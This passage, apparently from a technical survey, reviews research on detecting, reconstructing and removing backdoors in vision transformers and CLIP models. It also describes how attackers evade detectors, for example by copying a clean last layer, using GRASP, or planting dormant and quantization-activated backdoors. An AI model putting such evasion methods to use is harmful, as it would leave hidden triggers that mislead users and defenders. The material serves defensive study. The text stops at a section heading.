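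The weight edit clearly failed only against the blended picture on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the data poisoned, that trigger still worked on 53.9% of images after the edit. The success rate for every other attack fell below 5%, so the blended models account for most of the 15.9% average on that dataset. One possible reason is that the network recognises different pieces of the cartoon with different internal features, which a single direction cannot cover. This cannot fully explain the failure, because the edit worked against the blended picture on CIFAR-10.

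The small loss of clean accuracy also hides some damage. The appendix gives the precision and recall of each edited model, apparently for the target class. These are the results for the CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoned data, including two whose original success rate was too low for the main average:

| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Target class recognised before | Target class recognised after |
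|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted square | 78.7% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 81.8% | 91% | 70% |
| TrojanNN (optimised local trigger) | 99.7% | 0.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% | 90% | 0% |
| Blended picture | 99.5% | 53.9% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Warp | 75.8% | 0.0% | 71.4% | 70.9% | 75% | 14% |
| SSBA | 98.0% | 0.1% | 82.3% | 82.8% | 89% | 74% |
| BPP | 98.2% | 0.0% | 71.9% | 71.7% | 73% | 38% |

After the edit, the TrojanNN model no longer recognised any genuine images of the target class. That class makes up only 1% of the test set, so missing all of it lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. An attack success rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that the edit removed the backdoor, since a model that never predicts the target class would score zero even with its trigger detection intact. In these models the backdoor direction probably overlaps with the direction the network uses for the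 target class. The damage was smaller on TinyImageNet with 10% poisoned data, where recognition of the target class fell from 94% to 70% for the warp and by four points for TrojanNN and SSBA.

With SSBA, the edit had the opposite side effect. Before the edit, about half of the clean images that the CIFAR-100 model assigned to the target class belonged to other classes. Afterwards, none of the clean images it assigned to that class were misclassified, which may be why clean accuracy rose slightly.

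### Where the trigger reaches the [CLS] token

Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the steering test at every layer. In the first layers, adding the [CLS] direction hardly changed any predictions. Then, within two or three layers, it began to make the model classify clean images as the target class, which suggests that the [CLS] token normally receives the trigger's signal at about that depth.

The jump came earlier for the warp, BPP and SSBA than for the pasted square, TrojanNN and the blended picture. For SSBA, it came at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and layer 5 on the other two datasets. Smaller tests on DeiT and Swin showed a similar pattern. Swin has no [CLS] token, so its tests used the average of all tokens. The [CLS] direction, or the average-token direction in Swin, worked only in the last few layers for a pasted square but from about the middle of the network for a warp.

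Their explanation is that each token can detect a faint, spread-out trigger separately. Rounding the colours leaves a similar speckle in every patch, so the same small perceptron, applied to each token, can detect it anywhere. The [CLS] token then only has to collect the signal from many tokens. Detecting a fixed pattern depends on position, because an ear of the cartoon in one patch and a whisker in another must both count as evidence for the same trigger.

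The number of affected tokens alone cannot explain the order, because the blended picture changes every token, yet its signal appeared later than those of the other spread triggers. The pasted squares in *PASTA* also fit the explanation, since they usually worked only at the position used in training. If the explanation is right, faint triggers should survive patch shuffling better than a blended picture does. Karayalçin and colleagues did not test this prediction or trace the individual components that detect each trigger.

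Steering with all the tokens gave a different result. For the fixed patterns it worked from the earliest layers, but for the warp, BPP and another image-specific trigger it was less effective there. A calculation at the input to the first layer shows why. If xⱼ is patch j of a clean image, tⱼ the matching piece of the blended picture and m the strength of the blend, the average difference between the tokens is

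m(tⱼ − x̄ⱼ)E

where x̄ⱼ is the average of that patch over all images and E is the matrix that turns patches into tokens. Adding this to a clean token almost reproduces the blended image, so steering at this stage is nearly the same as applying the trigger.

For a warp T, which only moves and averages pixel values, the average difference is

(T(x̄) − x̄)ⱼE

The pixel changes from warping nearly cancel when averaged over many varied photographs, because the average photograph is a smooth blur that warping hardly alters. BPP's rounding errors are positive in some images and negative in others, so they also largely cancel. A common direction can appear only after the network has turned these varied pixel changes into a shared signal.

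### Evidence from adversarial examples

Another experiment located the same signal without steering. Karayalçin and colleagues took triggered images and searched for small pixel changes that would alter the prediction, limiting each change to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Between 20% and 50% of the images returned to their original class. They then compared the resulting change in the [CLS] token with the backdoor direction. A cosine similarity of −1 means that the two point in exactly opposite directions. For the TinyImageNet models with 5% poisoned data, the averages for images that returned to their original class were:

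| Trigger | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp | −0.20 | −0.88 | −0.86 | −0.87 | −0.90 |
| SSBA | −0.28 | −0.69 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| TrojanNN | −0.06 | −0.30 | −0.46 | −0.70 | −0.81 |

The search reversed the backdoor direction by layer 6 for the warp and SSBA, but only around layer 9 to a similar degree for TrojanNN. This matches the order from the steering test.

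The search sometimes found the backdoor when it started from clean images. In the CIFAR-100 models with 10% poisoned data, it sent 41% of 3,200 images to the target class for BPP, 8% for the pasted square, 4% for the warp and less than 1% for the blended picture. An even spread over 100 classes would give 1%. The images that reached the target class had moved along the backdoor direction by layer 6 in the BPP and warp models, with average similarities of 0.80 and 0.68, compared with 0.05 for the pasted square. The search could make only tiny changes, so it could imitate a faint trigger but not a white square.

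A defender could not rely on this as a test. For the pasted square and the warp, other classes attracted about as many images as the target class did. Results for SSBA were also inconsistent, with the target class attracting 2 of the 3,200 images on CIFAR-100 and 2,224 on TinyImageNet.

### Looking for the shortcut in the weights

Calculating the backdoor direction requires pairs of clean and triggered images, so only someone who knows the trigger can do it. A defender who has caught enough triggered images might estimate the direction by subtracting the average activation of ordinary images from that of the triggered ones, though differences in content would make the estimate less accurate. Karayalçin and colleagues used only matched pairs and do not present the weight edit as a defence. Recovering an unknown trigger is a separate problem, which other repair methods do not need to solve.

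Their detector needs neither the trigger nor any images. It assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut from the early layers to the target class. The final layer of a transformer has one readout vector cᵢ for each class i, and the score for that class depends on how well the [CLS] token aligns with cᵢ. The product cᵢᵀW therefore measures how strongly each input to an output matrix W pushes directly towards class i. In an ordinary model, early layers should push only weakly towards any one class.

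The detector works in three steps:

1. The defender calculates cᵢᵀW for every class and for the output matrices in the first few layers.
2. For each class, the defender counts the entries whose absolute value exceeds a threshold t. The count is the score sᵢ. (The formula in the paper counts these entries, while its text describes adding up their values.)
3. The defender compares the two highest scores:

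Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t)

Here σ is the standard deviation of all the scores except the highest. Taking the larger of σ and t avoids dividing by zero when no other class exceeds the threshold. If Z is above 3, the defender treats the model as backdoored and the top class as the likely target.

Before the edit, the small matrix W from the earlier example gives cᵀW = (2, 3) for a class with readout vector (0.6, 0.8) and (1, −1) for a class with readout vector (0.8, −0.6). With t = 1.5, the first class has a count of 2 and the second has a count of 0. If the two highest counts in a model with many classes were 14 and 2, and σ were 1.5, Z would be (14 − 2) / 1.5 = 8, provided t was no larger than σ.

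The detector easily found WaNet and BPP, with high Z values for the correct class across many thresholds and numbers of layers. SSBA was often borderline, and fewer settings exposed it. Local triggers such as TrojanNN left no clear sign at any setting. This fits the layer results, because a trigger that reaches the [CLS] token late does not require a shortcut in the early layers.

The detector takes about a minute per model and does best on the faint triggers that attention-based defences tend to miss. But the paper shows Z values for a grid of settings and gives no false alarm rate for clean models. A defender has to choose a setting without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, and trying many settings makes it more likely that some harmless class will stand out.

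### A detector for the last layer

Local triggers do seem to leave traces elsewhere in the weights. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, a detector that examines only the readout vectors and the biases, which are constants the last layer adds to each class's score. It builds a profile from 62 measures of how unusual each class is, such as the length of its readout vector, and compares that profile with those of clean models. This takes about one millisecond per model.

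DFBScanner detected 96.8% of the backdoored ViT-B/16 models trained on TinyImageNet. The seven attacks on that dataset included pasted squares and TrojanNN as well as blended pictures, warps and BPP. Across all four architectures tested on TinyImageNet, it flagged 6 of the 84 clean models (about 7%). A simpler detector that used only the average weight of each class failed on the transformers.

The detector is fast to run but takes a lot of preparation. Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean models and 864 backdoored ones to choose its measures and thresholds, and most defenders who download a single model have nothing comparable. The detector did not need examples of every attack. When they prepared it with a random half of the attacks, it still detected 96.8% of the backdoored TinyImageNet models. It also worked without reference models when they gave it a collection of similar models, most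 of them clean, and it identified the outliers.

### Attackers who control the training

Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full control of the training could avoid their detector fairly easily, but did not measure how easily. Yu and colleagues tested such attackers against DFBScanner, on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. When the attacker penalised unusual values in the last layer during training, the detection rate fell to 65.0% and 56.7%. When the attacker copied the last layer from a clean model and trained only the rest of the network, it fell to 11.7% and 2.5%. The second method lowered attack success by 8 to 9 points and clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points, which many attackers would accept.

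Copying a clean last layer might not be enough to evade the detector of Karayalçin and colleagues. The readout vectors would look normal, but the early layers could still push towards the target class, which would be visible in cᵢᵀW. An attacker would also have to suppress that alignment, perhaps by making the network recognise a faint trigger later than it otherwise would. Nobody appears to have tested whether a warp or a BPP trigger would work reliably under that constraint.

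## Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A detector that uses only a model's weights can flag the model as suspicious but can't identify what activates its backdoor. Trigger inversion is a method for reconstructing the trigger using only the model and some clean images. If it succeeds, the defender learns which class the attacker chose and can use the reconstructed trigger to help repair the model.

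### Neural Cleanse and its anomaly index

Many inversion methods follow Neural Cleanse (2019), which assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class. Making a clean model classify photographs of many different things as "dog" should take a large change to the images. If "dog" is the target of a pasted-square backdoor, changing a few hundred pixels is enough.

For each class y, Neural Cleanse searches for a mask m and a pattern t that minimise

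average over x of loss(f(x(1 − m) + tm), y) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term is small when the model f assigns the altered images to class y. The second contains the mask size ‖m‖₁, which is the sum of the mask's values over all pixels. λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The search adjusts m and t step by step to lower the total. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), a paper on dormant backdoors, used up to 300 steps per class, so a model with the 1,000 ImageNet classes would need up to 300,000.

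The result is one mask size per class. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes how Neural Cleanse looks for an outlier among them:

anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. One extreme value hardly affects it. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. An index above 2 marks the model as backdoored, and the smallest mask indicates the target class.

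Suppose a model has ten classes, and nine of them give mask sizes of 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103 and 105. The table shows the index for three possible values of the tenth:

| Tenth mask size | Median | MAD | Anomaly index | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.5 | 2.5 | 79.5 / 3.71 = 21.4 | Yes |
| 92 | 99.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 / 3.71 = 2.02 | Yes, barely |
| 94 | 99.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 / 3.71 = 1.5 | No |

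A mask of size 92 is only 8% smaller than the median, but it counts as an anomaly because the other sizes are so close together. The index measures how unusual a mask's size is for this model, not whether the mask resembles a trigger.

*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) equates an index above 2 with 95% confidence that the model has a backdoor. This overstates the confidence, because the smallest of many masks is more likely to be extreme than any one mask chosen in advance. If mask sizes in a clean model were independent and normally distributed, each class's mask would have a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations below the average size. The chance of at least one mask being that small would be about 21% with ten classes and 90% with 100.

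### What a small mask can represent

Mask size is the area of a change multiplied by its opacity. In a 224 × 224-pixel image, a solid square that fills one 16 × 16-pixel patch has a mask size of 256. A picture blended across the whole image at 20% opacity has a mask size of 0.2 × 50,176, or about 10,000, which is nearly forty times as large. This mask is unlikely to be smaller than the masks that Neural Cleanse finds for harmless classes, so an ordinary blended trigger breaks the assumption that the trigger is small.

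Reconstruction may still work when the blend is very faint. At 0.5% opacity, a blend across the whole image has a mask size of 251, slightly less than that of the solid square, and changes each pixel value by little more than one brightness level. Whether a trigger that faint can control the model depends on the attack.

Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger adds the same pattern to every image. No single mask and pattern can reproduce a warp exactly, though some other pattern might activate the same backdoor.

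Both assumptions still hold for a trigger that works in any position. A small mask exists because one copy is enough to activate the backdoor, but the search now has up to 196 equally good places for the square instead of one.

*PASTA* tested Neural Cleanse on backdoored versions of ViT-Tiny, trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Trigger | Type | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted square | Local | 7.05 |
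| BadViT | Patch-sized, optimised | 6.13 |
| Hidden trigger | Local | 3.53 |
| TrojViT | Several optimised squares | 1.97 |
| DBIA | Large optimised square | Below 2 |
| Warp | Spread | Below 2 |
| LIRA | Spread, optimised | Below 2 |
| *PASTA* | Patch-sized, works in any position | Below 2 |

As expected, Neural Cleanse found the small, conspicuous triggers and missed the spread-out ones. TrojViT and DBIA use local but large triggers, with L2 norms of 285 and 227 on this dataset, compared with 42 for the pasted square. TrojViT's anomaly index was so close to the threshold that a slightly different run might have flagged it.

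The reconstruction results for *PASTA*'s own trigger are harder to explain. *PASTA* argues that the trigger's effect is spread through the model's attention, so the reconstructed triggers are larger and differ less between classes. But the real trigger fills one patch and has a norm of only 2.1. Neural Cleanse could represent something close to it with a nearly transparent mask over that patch, much smaller than the mask for the pasted square. If so, the search missed a small solution.

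### Whether the search works on transformers

The high scores for pasted squares and BadViT show that a gradient search can find a trigger through a transformer's attention layers. *PASTA* did not run the same test on a convolutional network, so the failures on other triggers are not evidence that transformers are harder to search than convolutional networks.

Neural Cleanse also fails on convolutional networks when the trigger covers the whole image. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, tested it on small networks that classify digits and traffic signs. It identified only 10–11% of the target classes when the trigger was stripes over the whole image, compared with 99% and 70% when it was a pasted square. The assumption that the trigger is small therefore causes failures even in networks that don't use patches or attention.

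The search can go wrong even when the trigger is a small square. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that Neural Cleanse can get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that small adjustments can't improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* adds that the settings need careful tuning for the dataset, the model and even the shape and size of the trigger. Defenders can't tune the settings to the trigger's shape and size if they don't know them.

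Stopping too early can have the same effect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, shows how mask sizes changed during the search in two backdoored models. The target class had the smallest mask after the first round in one model, but in the other its mask was still larger than those of many harmless classes until the fifth round. K-Arm, a method from the programme, therefore uses both the size of each mask and how fast it is shrinking to choose the most promising class to work on next. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early method, and was slightly more accurate.

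### Rebuilding the class instead of the trigger

A search that works perfectly can still return something other than a trigger. In one example from *Pick your Poison*, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a trigger for the "airplane" class of a CIFAR-10 model, and the result looked like an airplane. Adding an airplane to a picture can legitimately make a classifier answer "airplane". The paper also shows a reconstructed pattern with near-perfect success for a class that no attacker had targeted, so a high success rate does not prove that a backdoor exists.

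Sun and colleagues observed the same problem in face recognition. Neural Cleanse tended to produce a face instead of the trigger when they ran it on a convolutional network that recognises 83 celebrities. They argue that the network trains on facial features for many more rounds than on the trigger, so the gradients favour those features.

The detection results were better than the appearance of the reconstructed triggers suggests. For a backdoor activated by a coloured square over the face, Neural Cleanse identified 95% of the target classes, and its reconstructed trigger worked on 99% of images. For a backdoor activated by a smile, the figures were 72% and 99%. A reconstructed trigger can therefore look wrong and still identify the right class. Detection failed for the backdoor with the striped trigger.

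Isolate Trigger avoids the face by reversing the search. It pushes an image away from its own class, rather than towards each candidate class, and records which class the model predicts instead. In a backdoored model, these changes lead to the target class unusually often and quickly. A refined version also trains a small clean model and uses it to separate regions that matter for ordinary recognition from those that matter only in the suspect model. It found at least 83% of the target classes in each of the seven tests, including those with stripes.

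The basic version is also fast because it doesn't search each class separately. On the face model, it took 0.5 seconds per image, compared with 250 for Neural Cleanse, but the refined step took 541 seconds. All the models in these experiments were convolutional. The method doesn't depend on convolutions, but its results on transformers could differ.

Some natural features act as triggers even though nobody planted them. Ex-Ray, another method from TrojAI, is designed to distinguish these from real backdoors by comparing two sets of internal units. One set accounts for the difference between two classes, and the other for the change that the reconstructed trigger causes. If two people differ only in their noses, for example, a "trigger" that changes the nose is probably natural. Reese and colleagues report that this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

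It would not help against an attacker who deliberately uses a natural feature, such as a smile, as the trigger. The difference between a natural shortcut and a backdoor is then in how the model learned it, which a search of the finished model cannot establish.

### What worked in the TrojAI contests

In TrojAI, which began in 2020, teams competed to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The table gives the scores that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion for three groups of teams. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

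| Contest rounds | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2020–21 (four rounds) | 0.90–0.92 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, 2022–23 (two rounds) | 0.93–0.96 | – | – |
| Text, 2021–22 (five rounds) | 0.92–0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Network traffic, 2024 | – | 0.71 | – |
| Large language models, 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

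A dash means the report lists no score, and the ranges cover only the rounds with one. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially once the models became larger. Results differed between teams, depending heavily on the details of each team's method. In August 2020, Indiana's detector had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, a measure that rises sharply with confident mistakes. A detector that gave every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor would have had a cross-entropy of 0.69.

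Purdue's method searched for the text the attacker wanted the model to produce, and SRI's looked for sequences the model had memorised unusually well. Their perfect scores on language models are therefore not evidence that triggers can be reconstructed.

The published image scores are weak evidence about vision transformers because they combine all the architectures in a round, and Reese and colleagues describe convolutional networks as the mainstay of computer vision in the programme's early years. The clearest evidence on transformers comes from text. DBS, a Purdue method, searched for trigger words in 1,584 transformer models from three rounds, and its detection accuracy was up to 43.4% higher than that of older search methods. Attention therefore did not prevent inversion in general. Text is harder to search than images in one respect, because a search can adjust pixels gradually but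 has to choose whole words.

Scanning time was another limit. In one object-detection round, teams had ten minutes per model. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average, because they had to check every combination of object, target class and position. Purdue's scanner took a few hundred seconds.

### Searching outside the pixels

A trigger that is large in pixels may be small in another description of the image. A faint ripple changes every pixel but only one frequency coefficient, so a search over frequencies could represent it with a mask that covers a single entry. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, generalise this idea. In symbols, the triggered image becomes

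x' = φ⁻¹(φ(x)(1 − m) + tm)

where φ converts the image to another description and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is Neural Cleanse's equation. UNICORN searches for φ together with the mask and pattern, so the defender need not know which description suits the trigger. To avoid rebuilding ordinary class features, it also requires the pattern to affect a separate part of the model's internal activations.

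According to Reese and colleagues, UNICORN's reconstructed triggers worked on an average of 95.6% of images across eight attacks and nine architectures. FeatureRE, a related method that constrains the search with patterns in the activations, classified 93% of models correctly in tests that included the warp. FeatureRE's figure is more useful for detection, because triggers reconstructed for clean classes can also work well. Neither figure is specific to vision transformers.

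Searching for the trigger over a transformer's input tokens offers little advantage over searching the pixels, since in ViT-B/16 the tokens can carry exactly the same information. Searching over tokens could still help if the penalty counted the patches that change instead of adding up pixel masks. This penalty would favour patch-sized triggers, including ones that change every pixel in the patch.

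A search deeper in the network would also have trouble distinguishing a backdoor from the normal features of a class. Every class has some change to the [CLS] token that makes the model predict that class, and a backdoor direction can overlap with the direction for genuine images of the target class. A useful search would have to find a change to the token that the same simple alteration of the pixels can produce in many different images.

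### DECREE: encoders without classes

An encoder such as CLIP's returns an embedding instead of a class, so there may be no list of classes to search. DECREE, a method from 2023, looks for a small pattern that makes the embeddings of different images nearly identical, because a trigger in a poisoned encoder should override the content of the image.

Jin and colleagues describe their version of the test. If s is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings and p is the mask size divided by the number of pixels, the search minimises

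p + 10 × max(0, 0.99 − s)

plus a small term that favours smooth masks. A similarity of 0.94 would add 0.5 to the total, as much as covering half the image, so the search has a strong incentive to reach 0.99. The test flags the encoder if p ends up below 0.10. In a 224-pixel image, this allows a solid square about 70 pixels wide or a faint mask over the whole image.

DECREE detected none of the backdoors that Jin and colleagues planted in ResNet-50. Their trigger changes the whole image slightly, and the pattern that DECREE recovered did not resemble it. Five of the ten backdoored models were dormant versions, which may explain why the test missed them. The other five had active backdoors that worked 87% of the time on average. Such a backdoor works if triggered images cross the boundary of the target class, even if their embeddings are less than 99% similar. DECREE also flagged none of the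 ten clean models. These results come from a convolutional encoder, so they don't show how well the test works on transformers.

A test of the encoder also misses any backdoor outside it, such as TrojViT's.

### InverTune: finding the target before the trigger

CLIP can compare an image with any text, so trying every possible target is impractical. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) first narrow the search to one target. They compute a single small change that disrupts the model's predictions on many images, without aiming for a particular class. They then record which class gains the most predictions. In a CLIP model with "mushroom" as the attacker's target, the share of images classified as mushrooms rose by 97 percentage points. The next largest gain was two points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

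This shortcut may not work on every model. When Karayalçin and colleagues ran similar searches on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, clean images almost never reached the target class of a blended backdoor.

Once InverTune has a likely target, it searches for a mask and pattern that minimise

5 × L_align + 0.5 × L_emb + L_sim + 0.01 × ‖m‖₁

The four terms have different purposes:

- L_align is small when the triggered image matches the target text better than other texts.
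- L_emb measures how far the image's embedding has moved from its original position.
- L_sim measures the visible difference from the original image.
- ‖m‖₁ is the mask size, as in Neural Cleanse.

The second term helps the search avoid reconstructing features of a mushroom, the target class, instead of the trigger. Sun, Li and colleagues found that triggered images formed a cluster in the embedding space separate from the genuine mushrooms. Limiting how far the embedding moves therefore favours a trigger over the features of the target class. Raising this term's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the success of the reconstructed trigger from 72% to 91% for the warp and from 80% to 90% for BadCLIP.

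Their tests also provide the most direct evidence on the smallness assumption. They repeated the search with different weights on the mask size and measured how often the reconstructed trigger activated the backdoor:

| Trigger | Type | Weight 0.005 | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted square | Local | 81.7% | 83.7% | 48.8% | 43.3% |
| BadEncoder | Local | 77.1% | 75.6% | 65.2% | 62.5% |
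| BadCLIP | Local | 91.1% | 89.7% | 59.9% | 20.8% |
| Blended picture | Spread | 94.0% | 90.2% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | Spread | 80.1% | 76.4% | 12.4% | 0.05% |
| Warp | Spread | 92.4% | 90.8% | 30.1% | 20.0% |

At the two lowest weights, the search found effective substitutes for all six triggers, even the warp, which a mask and pattern cannot reproduce exactly. At 0.05, the substitutes for local triggers still worked on about half of the images or more, while those for spread triggers worked on 30% or fewer. At 0.1, the search mostly failed to recover even the local BadCLIP trigger. The model and search method were the same throughout, so the stronger preference for small masks must have caused these declines.

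These measurements come from a convolutional version of CLIP. For two vision transformer versions, Sun, Li and colleagues report only the results after repair. The backdoor had almost disappeared by then, so the reconstructed triggers were evidently good enough for repair.

### CLIP-Inspector: faint instead of small

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) dropped the preference for small masks. It studied prompt tuning, in which a company adapts CLIP to its own classes by training a small extra network and leaving the image and text encoders unchanged. This network adjusts the text description of each class to suit the image. A dishonest training service can hide a backdoor in the network, where tests of the encoders would miss it.

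For each candidate class c, CLIP-Inspector searches for one change δ that it can add to every image. The change may cover the whole image but cannot alter any pixel value by more than 4 brightness levels out of 255. The search maximises

average over x of [l_c(x + δ) − max over k ≠ c of l_k(x + δ)]

where l_k is the model's score for class k. The formula compares the target only with its strongest competitor. If the target scores 0.28 and the best other class scores 0.25, the margin is 0.03, and the remaining classes don't matter. In tests on four datasets, this objective produced triggers that worked 91% of the time for the real target class, compared with 81% for the standard classification loss. For harmless classes, the rate was only about 5% with either.

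CLIP-Inspector needs 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to the model's classes and runs about 32 search steps per class. It then gives each class a score, which is high if the reconstructed trigger works often and the search reached a low loss. It flags the model if the highest class score is at least two standard deviations above the average.

Jindal and colleagues tested 50 models built on CLIP's ViT-B/16, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector flagged 38 of the 40 backdoored models and one of the ten clean ones, so it classified 47 correctly. Flagging every model would have classified 40 correctly, so AUC is a better guide than accuracy. CLIP-Inspector's AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, an inversion method that limits the number of changed pixels, and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which is no better than guessing.

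For each attack, the next table shows how many of the ten target classes each method identified, followed by how many harmless classes it flagged out of 434. BadCLIP in this table is a faint trigger over the whole image, from a different paper than the local trigger of the same name.

| Attack | CLIP-Inspector | Pixel Backdoor | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (spread) | 9, 0 | 6, 11 | 1, 30 |
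| Blended picture | 10, 1 | 10, 8 | 2, 24 |
| SIBA (few pixels, faint) | 10, 0 | 6, 15 | 0, 32 |
| Warp | 8, 1 | 2, 11 | 1, 35 |

CLIP-Inspector's results show that inversion can find triggers spread across an image in a vision transformer if the search allows faint changes to the whole image. Neural Cleanse's failure on the same models is therefore not evidence that the architecture prevents inversion. Neural Cleanse flagged far more harmless classes than real targets, which suggests that it often found patterns that any model would respond to. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Neural Cleanse, since none of the attacks used the solid square it was designed to find.

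The three errors occurred with aircraft models, textures and satellite images. Jindal and colleagues explain that these classes are hard to tell apart, which makes a backdoored class stand out less. The satellite dataset may also have suffered from having only ten classes. With n classes, no class can be more than about √(n − 1) standard deviations above the average. This limit is 7 for the 50 classes in most of the tests but only 3 for the satellite dataset, which is not far above the threshold of 2.

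Scanning 50 classes takes less than an hour on a data-centre graphics card, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse and eight for Pixel Backdoor. The defender can't use far fewer images without weakening the reconstructed triggers, which worked 5–10% less often with 500 images and 50–60% less often with 100.

Jindal and colleagues also planted backdoors directly in CLIP's image encoder, using three blended patterns, and CLIP-Inspector found those too. The researchers did not test triggers that depend on the meaning of an image, such as a particular object or expression. A faint change might not be able to imitate such a trigger.

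### Attackers who expect a search

A gradient search works better when patterns close to the trigger also activate the backdoor, because it can then approach the trigger gradually. An adaptive attacker can make the backdoor more selective, so that fewer of these patterns activate it. Jindal and colleagues tried this with BadCLIP, and the attack's own success rate fell from 98% to 64%. CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors reliably, although its reconstructed triggers worked about 20% less often. Reese and colleagues describe a more successful attempt, GRASP, which changes how the model responds to patterns close to the trigger. It evaded gradient-based inversion without making the attack less effective.

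An attacker can also deliver a model whose backdoor is not yet active. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* studied backdoors that activate when a user stores the model's weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory. When its search was stable, Neural Cleanse gave the original convolutional models an index below 2, so a defender who scanned only the original files would have approved them. After the weights were converted to lower precision, the index was above 2 in four combinations of model and dataset.

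The backdoor of Jin and colleagues stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model on clean data. Neural Cleanse flagged none of their five dormant ResNet-50 models and only one of the five fine-tuned ones. For that one, the real target was not among the five classes Neural Cleanse ranked as most suspicious. Scanning after fine-tuning was not enough because the trigger was still spread over the whole image.

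CLIP-Inspector, adapted to this setting, flagged all five backdoored CLIP models in the test, all of which use a vision transformer. The test included only backdoored models, so the false alarm rate on models that have had only ordinary fine-tuning is unknown.

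## Removing a backdoor from the weights

A defender who finds a backdoor can discard the model or try to remove only the backdoor. Researchers developed most repair methods on convolutional networks. Karayalçin and colleagues write that these methods perform significantly worse on vision transformers, citing the public leaderboard of BackdoorBench, a large comparison of attacks and defences. Results vary more in individual tests, where some repairs ruin a transformer before they remove the backdoor, while others work about as well as on a convolutional network.

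### Fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning

Fine-pruning relies on the assumption that the units that detect a trigger are mostly inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the units that activate least and retrains the rest on clean images. A unit that responds to both the trigger and clean images can remain after pruning.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for sensitive units instead of quiet ones. Small distortions of a backdoored network's units can set off the backdoor even without a trigger, so the units that make this possible are suspect. In simplified form, the defender minimises

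αL(m) + (1 − α) max over δ of L(m + δ)

where m contains one number between 0 and 1 for each unit, which scales that unit's weights. L is the loss on clean images, δ is a small distortion of those numbers, and α balances ordinary accuracy against resistance to the distortion. The defender then removes the units with the lowest values in m. ANP needs no retraining afterwards.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 defences against 12 attacks on three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16, and analysed one of the convolutional networks, PreAct-ResNet18, in detail. On that network, ANP did relatively well against all but a few attacks when 0.1% to 10% of the training data was poisoned. Against a wave-pattern trigger, it removed 328 units at 5% poisoning and 466 at 10%.

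*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) used the same benchmark to test repairs with very few clean images. The table shows the median attack success rate after repair across 288 combinations of attack, convolutional network, dataset and poisoning rate. IMS is the paper's own pruning method, and FT-SAM and SAU are specialised forms of retraining.

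| Method | 2 clean images per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 29.5% | 6.0% | 12.4% |
| ANP | 51.4% | 25.2% | 16.7% |
| IMS | 5.6% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| FT-SAM | 4.6% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| SAU | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

The two older pruning methods often leave a working backdoor even on the networks they were designed for. ANP's median loss of clean accuracy was zero, so it may have pruned too little in many cases.

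### Why single units are a harder target

Each channel in a convolutional network has its own filter, so a defender may be able to find the filters that respond to the trigger and delete them. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that features in a transformer's tokens need not correspond to single units. A feature is a direction, meaning a particular combination of all the numbers in a token, and a large model can use more of these directions than a token has numbers.

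Suppose a trigger adds a vector to a 768-number token and spreads it evenly, so that each number receives 1/√768, or about 3.6%, of the vector's length. If the defender deletes k of the numbers, the remaining share of the vector's squared length is

1 − k/768

Removing half of the backdoor's direction takes 384 deletions, which would also remove half of every other feature that is spread in the same way. Deleting only that direction would do far less damage, but the defender would have to know the trigger.

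The argument applies most directly to the tokens. Inside each perceptron, the network applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which gives individual units more distinct roles. The case against pruning those units is therefore weaker.

### Pruning a transformer's perceptrons

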